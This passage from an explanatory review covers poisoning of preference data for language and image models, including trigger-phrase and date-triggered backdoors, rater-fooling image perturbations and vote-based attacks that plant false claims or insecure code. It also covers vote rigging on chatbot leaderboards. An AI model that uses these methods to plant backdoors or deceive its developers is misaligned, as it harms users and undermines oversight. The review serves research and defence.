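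Any developer who read a handful of outputs would have noticed the most successful attacks. By the third round, the model worked the subject into almost every answer, whatever the question. In one of the poisoned training examples, advice on wrinkles ends by praising Coca-Cola for preventing thirst.

Baumgärtner and colleagues tested only an attacker who had read the dataset, so it is unclear how much reading it helped. Imitating honest answers makes the poison harder to detect but may weaken the attack. Across the 24 attacks, subjects whose poisoned answers differed more from the originals in word use tended to get more mentions both before and after the first round, though the link weakened after that.

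### Twenty-two models compared

Fu and colleagues avoided conspicuous results by ending each poisoned prompt with a trigger, the ordinary question "What do you think?" In both of their benchmark's tasks, the attacker leaves the instruction-tuning data clean and poisons only the preference data, editing existing rows instead of adding new ones. They then ran one pass of DPO on the preference data.

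In *content injection*, the attacker tries to make the model mention a target (Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration). GPT-4o-mini rewrote winning answers in HH-RLHF to mention the target, and the rewrites replaced the originals in 3% of the pairs (about 4,800). Success is the increase in the share of answers that mention the target, compared with a model trained on clean data.

In *alignment deterioration*, the attacker tries to make answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty. Fu and colleagues used UltraFeedback, a public dataset that scores each answer on four qualities, and flipped the labels of 5% of the pairs (3,098). They picked pairs whose answers had similar overall scores but differed sharply on the targeted quality, so that a flip would look like an honest judgement. Choosing these pairs takes data knowledge, but the dataset includes all the scores. They measured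 success by how far that quality dropped, as scored by a separate reward model on a scale of roughly 0 to 100.

The experiments covered 22 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The table compares the smallest and largest models in each of six families, with results averaged over each task's four targets.

| Family | Sizes compared | Extra mentions, in percentage points | Drop in quality, in points |
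|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 0.5B and 32B | 8.0 and 54.0 | 16.3 and 33.5 |
| Qwen-1.5 | 4B and 14B | 36.8 and 81.9 | 24.5 and 28.7 |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 9.7 and 15.0 | 13.1 and 17.3 |
| Llama-2 | 7B and 13B | 66.9 and 12.0 | 20.2 and 24.0 |
| Gemma-2 | 2B and 9B | 10.6 and 8.9 | 20.1 and 24.9 |
| Yi-1.5 | 6B and 9B | 2.3 and 0.7 | 24.1 and 26.9 |

The larger model was more vulnerable to content injection in three families and less vulnerable in the other three. The most vulnerable Qwen-2.5 model was the 14B, at 78.3 points. Fu and colleagues conclude that size does not reliably protect a model. For alignment deterioration, the larger model lost more quality in all six families. This may be because larger models had more quality to lose, since the measure is the drop in quality rather than the final level. Either way, the results give no reason to expect that much larger models would resist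 poisoning, although the largest one tested is small by 2026 standards.

Some of the low scores for content injection probably come from the weak trigger. With "What do you think?", mentions of Tesla rose by 5.6 points in Llama-3-8B and 64.8 in Qwen-1.5-14B. With "SUDO", Rando and Tramèr's trigger, they rose by 96.6 and 99.4. Unpoisoned prompts often contain ordinary questions but almost never "SUDO", so a model can much more easily associate "SUDO" with the attacker's answer. Testing a model with one trigger phrase is therefore not enough to show that it is resistant.

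A model can also learn a rule that covers triggers it has never seen. In another test, Fu and colleagues added the line "Current year: 2024" or "Current year: 2025" to the poisoned prompts, and used 2022 or 2023 in the clean ones. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. The score was still low for 2026 (28) and 2027 (32), but stayed at 63 for 2020 and 2021. An attacker could use such a rule to plant behaviour that begins on a date after the developer has finished testing.

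### How the effect grows with the share of poison

To see how much poison the attacker needs, Fu and colleagues varied the share from 0.01% to 5%. They report a log-linear relation, in which the logarithm of the frequency of mentions rises in a straight line with the share of poisoned pairs. For Tesla and Qwen-1.5-14B, the fitted line is

ln f = 154r − 7.36,

where f is the frequency of mentions and r is the share of poison. With no poison, f is about 0.06%, and each additional percentage point of poison multiplies it by about 4.7.

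They take this as evidence that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model substantially, but the formula suggests that small amounts do very little. With 0.1% of the data poisoned, or about 160 pairs, mentions of Tesla would rise from 0.064% to only 0.074%, because the frequency doubles with about every 720 extra pairs. If the attacker poisoned 3% of the data, or about 4,800 pairs, the last 1,000 would account for about 60% of the effect.

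The fit is also unreliable at the shares that matter most. At 3%, the line for Tesla predicts mentions in about 6.5% of answers, but the main experiment found an increase of 64.8 points. The line for Trump and Llama-3-8B predicts 189%, which is impossible. The formula at best roughly describes what happens at low shares, and it does not give a safe limit.

### Learning a preference without writing the text

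*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (October 2026) tested a larger share of poison, with much less success. The attacker wrote 10% of the pairs in a version of HH-RLHF, all with prompts about AI, the topic that served as the trigger. In each pair, the winning answer was hostile to AI and the losing one gave similar information without the hostility. After one pass of DPO, Pythia-2.8B gave hostile answers to 30% of new prompts about AI, and Qwen2.5-7B to 7%, up from 1% for both. Yet both models came to favour the attacker's answer in about 99% of the poisoned training pairs.

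An example with invented numbers shows how both results can hold. Suppose that, before training, a model writes a particular hostile answer once in a million attempts and the neutral answer it is paired with once in a thousand. After DPO, it writes the hostile answer once in 500,000 attempts and the neutral one once in ten million. The hostile answer is now 20 times as likely as the neutral one, so the model has learned the preference, but it still almost never writes the hostile answer. Most of the probability that the neutral answer lost has gone to answers outside the pair, and many of these may be neutral too.

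The two measurements also used different prompts. The 99% was measured on pairs the model had trained on, and the 30% and 7% on prompts it had never seen. A model could memorise which answer won in each training pair without learning a general hostility to AI. The experiment does not show how much of the gap comes from memorising and how much from the way DPO compares answers.

Imitation training is more dangerous in this respect because it directly raises the probability of the attacker's text. In the same paper, backdoors planted through imitation worked in 82% to 100% of tests when 2% to 10% of the data was poisoned, although the tasks were different. The developer in Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiments used imitation at every stage, which may be why mentions sometimes approached 100%. Their results are therefore a poor guide to how the same pairs would affect a model trained with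 DPO.

But DPO does not always protect the developer. Qwen-1.5-14B mentioned the attacker's chosen name in most triggered answers after DPO with only 3% of the data poisoned. Inserting one name after a fixed phrase is probably easier to learn than taking a hostile attitude to a whole topic. The 7% and 30% also come from single runs on two models, and Fu and colleagues' results differed between models by more than that gap.

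### Images that honest raters label for the attacker

The attackers described so far all choose which answer is marked as preferred. Duan and colleagues studied BadReward, an attack on image generators that also works when honest raters do the labelling. The attacker wants an ordinary word in the prompt to produce a feature the user didn't ask for, such as "CEO" producing a bald person.

The attack uses the fact that many reward models look at images through a fixed, publicly available encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers. The attacker proceeds in four steps:

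1. Generate three images for a prompt about a CEO: a good one with hair, a bald one, and a poor one with hair.
2. Change the pixels of the good image slightly, so that the encoder's output for it moves as close as possible to its output for the bald image. No colour value may change by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.
3. Submit the altered image and the poor one for labelling. Raters see a good picture and a bad one, and choose the good one.
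4. Wait for the developer to train on the pair. The reward model receives numbers that resemble those of a bald CEO, together with a label saying that this image won.

In a blind test with 120 such pairs, a panel of three annotators preferred the altered image in 92% and flagged fewer than 1% as abnormal. A reviewer who rechecked the labels would therefore confirm nearly all of them. The best of six statistical filters did little better, finding 6.4% of the poisoned pairs when set to flag 1% of the clean ones.

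Duan and colleagues tested the attack on a public dataset of 44,900 pairs, of which about 900 (2%) were poisoned. They trained two image generators, SDXL and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with DPO and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that, like PPO, rewards only the model's own outputs. The table shows how often the unwanted feature appeared in images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium.

| Word in the prompt | Unwanted feature | Clean model | After DPO | After GRPO |
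|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Strawberry | 6.3% | 96.9% | 89.8% |
| CEO | Baldness | 9.4% | 92.2% | 64.8% |
| Traffic accident | Blood | 4.7% | 40.6% | 92.6% |
| Cat | Anime style | 0.0% | 15.6% | 2.0% |

The attack on cats failed because the clean model never drew a cat in anime style in 256 attempts, so GRPO had almost no such images to reward. SDXL drew cats in anime style in 3.9% of its images before the attack, and the same attack on it reached 53% under GRPO and 83% under DPO.

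This attacker needs more knowledge than one who controls the labels. They must know the reward model's design and have a copy of its encoder or, under DPO, the generator's image encoder. Duan and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew neither model but chose the winners and submitted images that openly showed the feature. With the same share of poison, the altered images shifted the reward model's scores at least as far as those openly showing the feature. Knowing the encoder can therefore make up for having no control over the labels. The attack would be difficult to copy in text, where a reader can see every changed word.

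### Whether clean data dilutes the poison

Adding clean rows to a poisoned dataset can strengthen the poison's effect, as Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found with imitation training in *Homeopathic Learning*. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to prompts from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists alone, never answered in German. When they added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered Michael in German 72% of the time and everyone else in English.

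Clarke and colleagues suggest that the ordinary lists show the model what is special about the poisoned ones. In the poisoned data, the task of writing numbers and the name Michael always appear together, so training can attribute the German to the task, which has no effect on later conversations. The ordinary lists contain the task without the German and leave the name as the only explanation. In their simplified model of this process, the share of the hidden behaviour that the trigger brings out is

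L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c)),

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, q measures how similar the two kinds of task are, and a and c describe how strongly training resists linking the behaviour to the task or to the trigger. With their illustrative values of a = 50 and c = 1,500, and identical tasks (q = 1), 5,000 poisoned examples give an L of 3% on their own and 76% with 100,000 clean ones.

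None of these experiments used preference data, so they do not show that honest pairs strengthen a poisoned preference dataset. Clarke and colleagues cite Rando and Tramèr's work as a case where clean data weakened the poison. The effect also depends on a trigger, and Baumgärtner and colleagues' attack does not use one.

The work still matters for attacks like Fu and colleagues', because a public dataset already contains thousands of similar prompts without the trigger. A developer who trained a test model on only a suspicious batch of rows might find nothing wrong and then get a backdoor from the full file. The work is also a reason to report the number of poisoned examples as well as their share. With 100,000 clean lists, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 poisoned ones to learn the German, and the same share in a much smaller dataset could have no effect. To find out whether this happens with preferences,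 researchers would have to keep the number of poisoned pairs fixed and vary only the number of honest ones.

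## Experiments with ordinary users who can only write prompts and vote

An attacker who adds rows to a public dataset can write the winning answer, but a chatbot user can only choose a prompt and approve or disapprove of the model's response. The user therefore cannot approve a false claim unless the model writes it. Two studies tested whether a malicious user can get round this limit with carefully chosen prompts.

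### How a vote can teach a false claim

The attacker in Hillel and colleagues' study needs to know only that the company collects votes and may train on them. The attacker writes a prompt that makes the model choose at random, with about equal odds, between a true statement and a false one. The attacker then upvotes the false statement and downvotes the true one, and the company later trains on these votes along with everyone else's.

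Hillel's team first tested whether models would write the false statement when prompted to. Zephyr-7B, the open model they used for the main experiments, included it in 68% of attempts, sometimes surrounded by other text. Qwen2.5-7B produced it in 47% of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5 in 43%. The team did not train GPT-5 on any votes, so its result shows only that an attacker can get a much stronger model to write the text.

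KTO's loss for an approved response, when the developer gives approvals and disapprovals equal weight, is

loss = 1 − σ(β(r − z₀)),

where r = log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) and z₀ is the reference point for the policy's overall drift. Hillel and colleagues explain the attack by saying that it picks prompts for which r is near zero, where the loss is steep. But r compares the policy with the model before training, so when training starts, r and z₀ are zero for every response, likely or unlikely. Every approval then has the same weight, β/4.

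The even split also helps by maximizing the average effect of each attempt. Suppose the model can give only the two statements, and gives the false one with probability p. One approval shifts the model's preference between them by an amount proportional to 1 − p, because a response that is already almost certain can hardly become more likely. The attacker can approve the false statement only when it appears, which happens in a share p of attempts, so the average effect per attempt is proportional to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.01 when p is 0.01 or 0.99. If the attacker also disapproves of the true statement whenever it appears, the average effect doubles at any value of p.

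DPO needs a pair of responses, one with each statement, in which the false one is marked as preferred. The attacker's chance of getting such a pair depends on p, although the size of DPO's first update doesn't. Two independent responses contain one of each statement 50% of the time when p is 0.5, and 2% of the time when p is 0.01. An ordinary thumbs button doesn't produce pairs, so the attacker would need a chatbot that shows two responses side by side, or a developer who matches approved and disapproved responses to the same prompt.

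With either objective, the model may not repeat the false claim when it answers ordinary questions, because the attacker voted on responses to an unusual prompt. In a second version of the attack, the attacker therefore ends the prompt with a question that other users are likely to ask, so that the model links the false claim to that question.

### What 200 votes achieved

In the main experiments, Hillel and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 examples. The attacker supplied 200 of them (10%), and the rest came from UltraFeedback. In one test, the attacker tried to teach the model that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. After training, the researchers gave the model a true statement and a false one about wags and had it choose between them.

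| What the attacker can do | How often the model chose the false statement |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no attack) | 5% |
| Write prompts and vote | 51% |
| Write prompts that include the likely question, and vote | 65% |
| Write the training examples directly | 97% |

All three attackers had the same goal and the same 200 examples, and none needed to know the developer's data or model. The gap between 65% and 97% therefore mainly reflects their different levels of access. An attacker who writes examples can pair the plain question directly with the false answer, which a user cannot do, however much they know about the developer's system. Better knowledge might still help a user choose prompts, but the study did not test this.

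Random guessing between the two statements would give 50%, so at 51% the model had gone from rejecting the false statement to choosing about evenly between the two. The test also resembled the training, since it listed two statements just as the attacker's prompts had, and the votes in training rewarded the false one. Part of the rise may come from the model learning which of two sentences to pick, without learning that wags exist.

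A developer would be unlikely to notice the attack in routine tests. Scores on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning stayed around 60%, close to the original 63%.

The attack also worked with false financial news, such as a report of a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index. It raised the model's rate of choosing the false headline from 34% to 80.7%. The high starting rate shows that the model's predictions on such questions were already uncertain.

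### Weaker results in open-ended answers

Users seldom ask a chatbot to choose between two prepared statements. When Hillel and colleagues let the model answer questions about invented animals or financial news in its own words, the votes had no effect on its answers. This held for datasets of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 examples, with 10% to 40% poisoned. In a preliminary run with 5,000 malicious examples out of 10,000, the false claim appeared in 16% of answers.

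An attacker who wrote the examples directly got the false claim into 93% of open-ended answers with a 10% share. By this more realistic measure, an attacker who could not write responses lost nearly all of this effect, a larger drop than the 32 percentage points in the table.

Insecure code was the exception, with a larger effect in open-ended answers than in forced choices. The attacker wanted the model to write programs that contact a cryptocurrency exchange without checking that they have reached the real server. When 200 of the 2,000 training examples were malicious, the model left out the check in 60% of open-ended answers and 53% of forced choices. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor something it can already do than to teach it a new fact. The training examples were also more like the test, because they contained ordinary coding requests and whole programs.

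The forced-choice results may also depend on unusually strong training. To stop the model from collapsing under KTO in the open-ended tests, the team cut the learning rate (how far each update moves the model) to a fifth of its earlier value and made three passes over the data instead of one. A developer who needs a chatbot that writes well would probably choose these gentler settings too.

### Is the attack as strong under DPO?

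Hillel and colleagues repeated the experiment on the invented animals with DPO. The effect on forced choices was between a tenth and a quarter as large as under KTO, although they describe the effects as "comparable to KTO". They report 11% for forced choices and 5% for open-ended answers. It is unclear whether 11% is the new rate or the rise above the 5% forced-choice baseline, so the rise was either 6 or 11 percentage points. Under KTO, it was 46 points for the simpler attack and 60 for the stronger one.

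The result supports the paper's broader conclusion that the attack isn't tied to one training method. But a user might need many more votes if the developer trains with DPO. The team kept the DPO settings as close as possible to the KTO settings, and different ones might have produced a stronger attack. Some of Fu and colleagues' attacks worked against DPO, but their attacker wrote the winning responses.

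In these experiments, a script rather than real users assembled the conversation logs from prepared prompts and responses and assigned every vote. A user voting by hand on Qwen2.5-7B's responses, and approving only the false statements, would have needed about 430 attempts to give 200 approvals. The simulation also left out any processing a company does between collecting votes and training, such as removing repeated prompts or combining votes with other signals. The team contacted major providers about the weakness but did not attack a deployed chatbot.

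### Poison that enters through the prompts alone

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, earlier studied an attacker who writes prompts but doesn't vote. This attacker has recipe knowledge. They expect the developer to collect customers' prompts, have the policy answer them during PPO, and reward harmless answers, but they have never seen the policy or the reward model. They want the model to become abusive whenever a prompt mentions a certain politician.

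The attacker looks for mistakes that the reward model already makes, whereas Rando and Tramèr's annotator had to corrupt the reward model first. If a prompt draws an abusive response that the reward model scores as harmless, PPO reinforces the abuse. Because every prompt the attacker submits contains the politician's name, the language model may come to associate the name with abuse.

Chen and colleagues found suitable prompts with two public substitutes, the small language model GPT-2 and a classifier for offensive language. Their selection method ran existing prompts through GPT-2 and kept those whose responses were toxic but scored well. Their generation method put an abusive sentence that scored well into the prompt. Language models tend to repeat text, and the method used an automated search to make repetition more likely.

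They tested both methods on Llama 2 7B with about 4,000 training prompts, so 1% was about 40 prompts. The table shows the average toxicity of the trained model's responses, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Share of prompts poisoned | Selection, name absent | Selection, name present | Generation, name absent | Generation, name present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.109 | 0.138 | 0.078 | 0.254 |
| 5% | 0.156 | 0.169 | 0.131 | 0.179 |
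| 10% | 0.120 | 0.168 | 0.134 | 0.184 |
| 20% | 0.079 | 0.203 | 0.129 | 0.232 |
| 50% | 0.136 | 0.204 | 0.139 | 0.217 |

The original model scored 0.079 without the name and 0.074 with it. The paper's most prominent result, a toxicity score more than three times as high when the name is present, comes from the generation method at 1%. This is the largest of the ten differences, and most of it disappears at 5%. Five times as much poison should not make the attack so much weaker, which suggests that the scores vary a good deal by chance. In eight of the ten cases, toxicity also rose in responses to prompts without the name, so the attack was less well hidden than a backdoor should be.

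Chen and colleagues compared selected and generated prompts on three smaller models, training each model on two sets of prompts, and included a control in which the attacker submitted random sentences containing the name. Averaged over the six combinations of model and prompt set, toxicity when the name was present was 0.19 with clean data, 0.21 with random sentences, 0.24 with selected prompts and 0.28 with generated ones. Preparing on substitute models therefore helped the attacker on average, though in one of the six cases random sentences worked better than both methods.

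The experiment used weak models for the developer's side, even for the time. The reward models were small public classifiers of toxicity or sentiment, not models trained on people's preferences between responses. The paper acknowledges that a better reward model would make fewer mistakes for attackers to exploit, and that a more capable chatbot might refuse many of the prompts.

Chen's team also estimated that two to ten users could supply 1% of the prompts, based on training sets of 4,000 to 20,000 prompts and on InstructGPT, whose users contributed about 38 prompts each. If a developer trained on 10 million prompts, 1% would be 100,000 prompts, which would take about 2,700 such users. A larger dataset protects a developer only if an attack needs a certain share of the data rather than a certain number of examples.

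### Does the number or the share of poisoned examples decide?

The best evidence that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share of the data, comes from work on other kinds of training. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied pretraining, in which a model first learns to write from a large body of text. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger ones proportionally more text. Each training set included 100, 250 or 500 documents in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, though the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13B model's training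 text. One hundred documents were not enough for any size.

They found much the same when they trained finished chatbots to imitate sample answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch to German after a trigger in over 80% of tests once it had seen between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. For a backdoor in Llama 3.1 8B that unlocked harmful answers, Souly and colleagues fitted the formula

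success rate = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^k),

where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples. The formula gives 80% success with about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000. They warn that other formulas could fit the same results, so it is a poor guide to much larger datasets.

Hillel and colleagues make the same claim about votes. When they mixed 100 malicious examples on financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time, up 39 points from the 34% baseline. With 200 malicious examples in 2,000, the rise was about 47 points. Using half as many malicious examples, at a tenth of the share, reduced the effect by only about a sixth.

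Rando and Tramèr found that a backdoor survived PPO only when the attacker had poisoned about 5% of the pairs. This result is usually cited as evidence that the share of poisoned pairs matters rather than the number, but they used one dataset size throughout, so the two rose together. The threshold could equally be 2,130 pairs, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen in a dataset ten times as large. The log-linear relation that Fu and colleagues found between the share of poisoned data and its effect has the same limitation.

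| Study | Training | Poisoned examples | Size of the dataset | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Pretraining | 250 documents | 6 to 260 billion tokens | Gibberish after the trigger at every size |
| Souly and colleagues | Imitation, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 50 to 90 | 1,000 to 100,000 examples | Over 80% success at every size |
| Hillel and colleagues | KTO | 100 | About 10,000 examples | False headline in 73% of forced choices |
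| Rando and Tramèr | Reward model and PPO | About 2,130 | 42,537 pairs only | Visible backdoor |

The theoretical bounds suggest how to reconcile these results. The minimum number of flips grows with the dataset when the extra honest pairs contradict what the attacker wants, and stays the same when they are unrelated to it. In the experiments where the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their proportion, nearly all the added data was unrelated to the attack. Ordinary pretraining text doesn't contain the trigger. In the Llama experiments, Souly and colleagues increased the number of harmless instructions up to a hundredfold, but always included exactly as many refusals of harmful requests as poisoned examples. Hillel's ordinary data were general questions and answers, not honest votes on the same financial headlines. Hillel's team give a similar explanation, that clean feedback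 mostly pushes the model in unrelated directions and so cannot cancel the attack.

Honest examples that address the attacker's subject can greatly weaken an attack. After poisoning GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, Souly and colleagues trained it further on German questions with English answers. About 100 of these examples cut the attack's success rate to below 30%. Timing may explain part of this drop, because clean data weaken a backdoor more when they come after the poisoned data than when they are mixed in with it. In Llama, a long run of harmless instructions after the poisoned examples also removed the backdoor almost completely.

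Honest contributors provide little data on secret triggers and obscure subjects, so the number of poisoned examples probably predicts an attack's success there better than their share of the data does. The share matters more when many honest votes affect the behavior being attacked, as they did in the RankPoison attack, which aimed to make answers longer.

In imitation training on 30,000 examples, Clarke and colleagues found that their hidden German-speaking behaviour was strongest when 30% of the examples were poisoned and vanished when all of them were, which neither side predicts. The number of poisoned examples still mattered in another experiment, which used old-fashioned bird names to give the small model Gemma-3-4B a nineteenth-century persona. With 600 poisoned examples and 20,000 clean ones, the persona appeared in 77.3% of responses to the trigger. With 100 poisoned examples in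 a dataset of the same total size, it appeared in 7.7%.

### One user among millions

*LLM Hypnosis* says in its abstract that a "single unprivileged user" can change a model's behaviour for everyone. One person could cast 200 votes, but in the experiment those votes were 10% of the data. In a training set of a million examples, like the one Meta assembled from its users' feedback, they would be 0.02%. The smallest share in Hillel's experiments was about 1%, or 50 times as much.

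Even if only the number of malicious examples in the training set matters, a company's size can still protect it. Suppose users cast 100 million votes and the company trains on a random million of them. About two of the attacker's 200 votes would be included, and the attacker would have to cast about 10,000 to get 100 into the training set. With random selection, the number included depends on the attacker's share of all the votes. The protection is weaker if the company deliberately keeps feedback on rare subjects, because a few malicious votes could then make up most of its feedback on one of them.

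The effect of a malicious vote also depends on how the company uses votes. KTO trains the policy directly on each vote, so a malicious user can influence the model unusually directly. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a chatbot in commercial use, reports that models trained to predict thumbs-ups were too easy for reinforcement learning to exploit, so the chatbot's developers used these models' predictions only as extra scores for ranking candidate responses. In that setup, a malicious vote could affect what the chatbot learned only if it changed the prediction model and the new prediction outweighed the other scores.

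## Voting and rating platforms: simulations on real votes and observed manipulation

Film sites and online shops faced dishonest ratings long before chatbots collected votes. Their recommender systems suggest items to a customer by finding other customers with similar tastes. *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit* (Lam and Riedl, 2004) studied sellers who submit false ratings so that such a system recommends their products more often. Using a large set of film ratings, Lam and Riedl tested whether the damage depends on the algorithm, the item under attack, and whether the site shows recommendations or predicted ratings. They also tested how easily the site's operator could detect the attack. According to *Is Trust Robust?*, a later analysis of attacks on recommenders, Lam and Riedl also considered the knowledge an attack requires and its cost.

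The attacker invents customers. Each fake customer gives the target item the top rating and also rates other items, so that the algorithm treats the profile as similar to real ones. The attacker's knowledge determines how convincing these extra ratings are. *MovieLens; Collaborative Filtering; Shilling Attacks*, a public dataset that adds fake profiles to a million real film ratings, includes several kinds:

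- In a random attack, the extra ratings ignore what other people thought of each film.
- In a bandwagon attack, the fake customers also praise a few films that everyone knows are popular.
- In an average attack, they rate each film close to its average, so the attacker needs to know those averages.
- In a perfect-knowledge attack, the attacker knows the ratings in full detail.

The average attack shifts recommendations considerably more than the random attack, so knowing items' average ratings helps an attacker. But many sites display these averages, so anyone can use them. Sites that compare language models also publish their scores, which helps dishonest voters in a similar way.

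### From votes to a ranking

The comparison site Arena, also known as LMArena and formerly as Chatbot Arena, ranks language models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, and two randomly chosen models answer it anonymously. The visitor picks the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. Researchers call each comparison a battle.

LMArena uses the Bradley-Terry formula to turn votes into one score per model, whereas a reward model scores each response. It counts a tie as half a win and half a loss. It then scales the scores so that a model with a 100-point lead over another is expected to win 64% of their battles.

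The site fits all the scores together, so a vote can change the rank of a model that took no part in the battle. Suppose model A has won 50 of 100 battles against model C, model B has won 60 of 100 against C, and A and B have never met. A then has the same score as C, and B is about 70 points ahead of both. If an attacker adds 21 votes for C against B, C leads B by 61 wins to 60, and B drops below both C and A, even though A was in none of the added battles.

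### A changed rank is not a changed model

Researchers have released some of LMArena's votes, in sets of about 57,000, 100,000 and 140,000. Each record holds a prompt, two models' answers and the vote, so anyone could use these sets as preference data.

A leaderboard uses only the record of which model won each battle, but a reward model learns from the text of the answers, without the models' names. Dishonest votes for one model's answers would therefore teach a reward model to prefer that model's style. An attacker can also help a target model on the leaderboard by voting for the worse answer in battles between other models, and those votes would teach a reward model to prefer worse answers in general.

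The leaderboard studies described below show that dishonest votes can change a model's rank. None of them trained a model on the rigged votes, so they don't show how much the same votes would change a trained model. Label-flipping experiments and poisoned public datasets show that false preferences can change a trained model in principle. But those attackers could choose which pairs to flip or write, whereas a visitor to LMArena has to vote on whichever two models the site picks.

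### How close the rankings are without an attacker

Some ranking positions are nearly tied even when the votes are honest. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) searched for small sets of votes whose removal would change a ranking. They estimated each vote's influence, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the scores to confirm the change. In a set of 57,477 LMArena votes, removing two moved GPT-4-1106-preview from second place to first, ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview. Removing three changed which models were in the top five.

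In the two votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these influence Bradley-Terry scores the most. If the scores give a model a 95% chance of winning, one loss cancels 19 wins.

| Comparisons | Total | Removals that change first place | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| Basketball games in the NBA | 109,892 | 17 | 0.02% |
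| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 | 0.09% |
| WebDev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, expert votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

MT-bench was by far the most stable of the language-model rankings. Huang, Shen and colleagues suggest that its expert raters and 80 carefully designed questions explain its stability. MT-bench also compares only six models, which probably leaves wider gaps between them.

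*A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) extended the test to added and reversed votes. On the same 57,477 votes, reversing three or adding nine changed first place. Its search took five removals to change first place, while the earlier search took two, so such counts are best read as upper limits on the fewest votes needed.

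These very small numbers mostly reflect near-ties between models. Oyarhoseini and colleagues found that a model needs about 13 times as many changes, on average, to overtake its neighbour by more than the statistical uncertainty in their scores. Thirty random changes barely affected the order. These searches also overstate what an outsider can do, because they select the votes to change with hindsight from a finished dataset, and a visitor cannot delete or reverse anyone else's vote.

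### Voting in every battle

A more realistic attacker can only add votes. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated this on about 1.7 million past LMArena votes covering 129 models. They kept 90% of the votes as the existing record and added rigged ones. Their attacker may or may not know four things:

- the past votes themselves, or only the public scores
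- which two models are taking part in each battle
- how the site chooses the models
- how other people vote during the attack

On the real site, the attacker would see the public scores and have to guess the rest.

The simplest attack is to vote for the target whenever it appears. If the site picks each of 129 models equally often, the target appears in about one battle in 65, or roughly 310 times in 20,000 battles. The attacker gains nothing from the other battles. Min and colleagues instead propose voting in every battle for whichever outcome most helps the target. One version recalculates the ranking from the full record of past votes, and another estimates the effect from the public scores.

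The targets began in about 92nd place on average. When the attacker knew every model's name, 20,000 rigged votes raised a target by about four places on average if the attacker voted for the target and abstained whenever it did not appear, and by about ten if they voted in every battle. Those votes amounted to about 1.3% of the existing record. The next table shows what happened when Min and colleagues made the attack harder in one respect at a time.

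| Difficulty | Places gained, target's battles only | Places gained, every battle, past votes known | Places gained, every battle, public scores only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models unknown in 10% of battles | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Models unknown in 50% of battles | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Target appears half as often | 3 | 8 | 8 |
| Target never appears | 0 | 5 | 6 |
| 20,000 votes by other people | 5 | 10 | 9 |
| 100,000 votes by other people | 4 | 10 | 8 |

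Only some of these comparisons isolate the effect of the attacker's knowledge. When the target appears less often, for example, the attacker loses opportunities as well as information. The first two rows vary only knowledge, and they show that recognising the models helps a great deal, while reading the past votes helps much less. When some models were unknown, the attacker who had only the public scores did at least as well as the one with the full record. Min and colleagues suggest that this is because the attacker with only the public scores keeps using the original scores, so earlier mistakes in identifying models don't distort later decisions.

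The past votes were more useful in a smaller and more realistic simulation, with 25 models and about 23,000 votes. The attacker had to recognise the models with a classifier, which named the right one in about 79% of tests. An attacker who voted in every battle raised four target models by an average of about five places with the full record of past votes, and about three with only the public scores. An attacker who voted only for the target raised it by fewer than two places, even with perfect recognition. Each new vote moves the scores further in a small dataset, so the original scores may go out of date sooner.

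Min and colleagues write in their abstract that "hundreds of new votes" can improve a ranking. That may be enough to move a model up a place or two where models are close together, but the gains in the table took 20,000 votes.

Oyarhoseini and colleagues later reduced the number of votes the attack needed by choosing votes by their estimated influence on the gap between the target and its nearest rival. Across several datasets, their method needed about 74 votes, compared with 92 for Min and colleagues' method.

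### Recognising anonymous models

These voting attacks all depend on identifying which anonymous model wrote an answer. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) found this easy in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*. They collected answers from 22 models and trained simple statistical classifiers to recognize those of a chosen model. With suitable prompts, the classifiers were more than 95% accurate for most of the models, and they cost about $440 to build.

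They then simulated an attacker who votes only when the target seems to be present. They counted the attacker's votes and interactions, meaning all the prompts submitted, including those that led to no vote.

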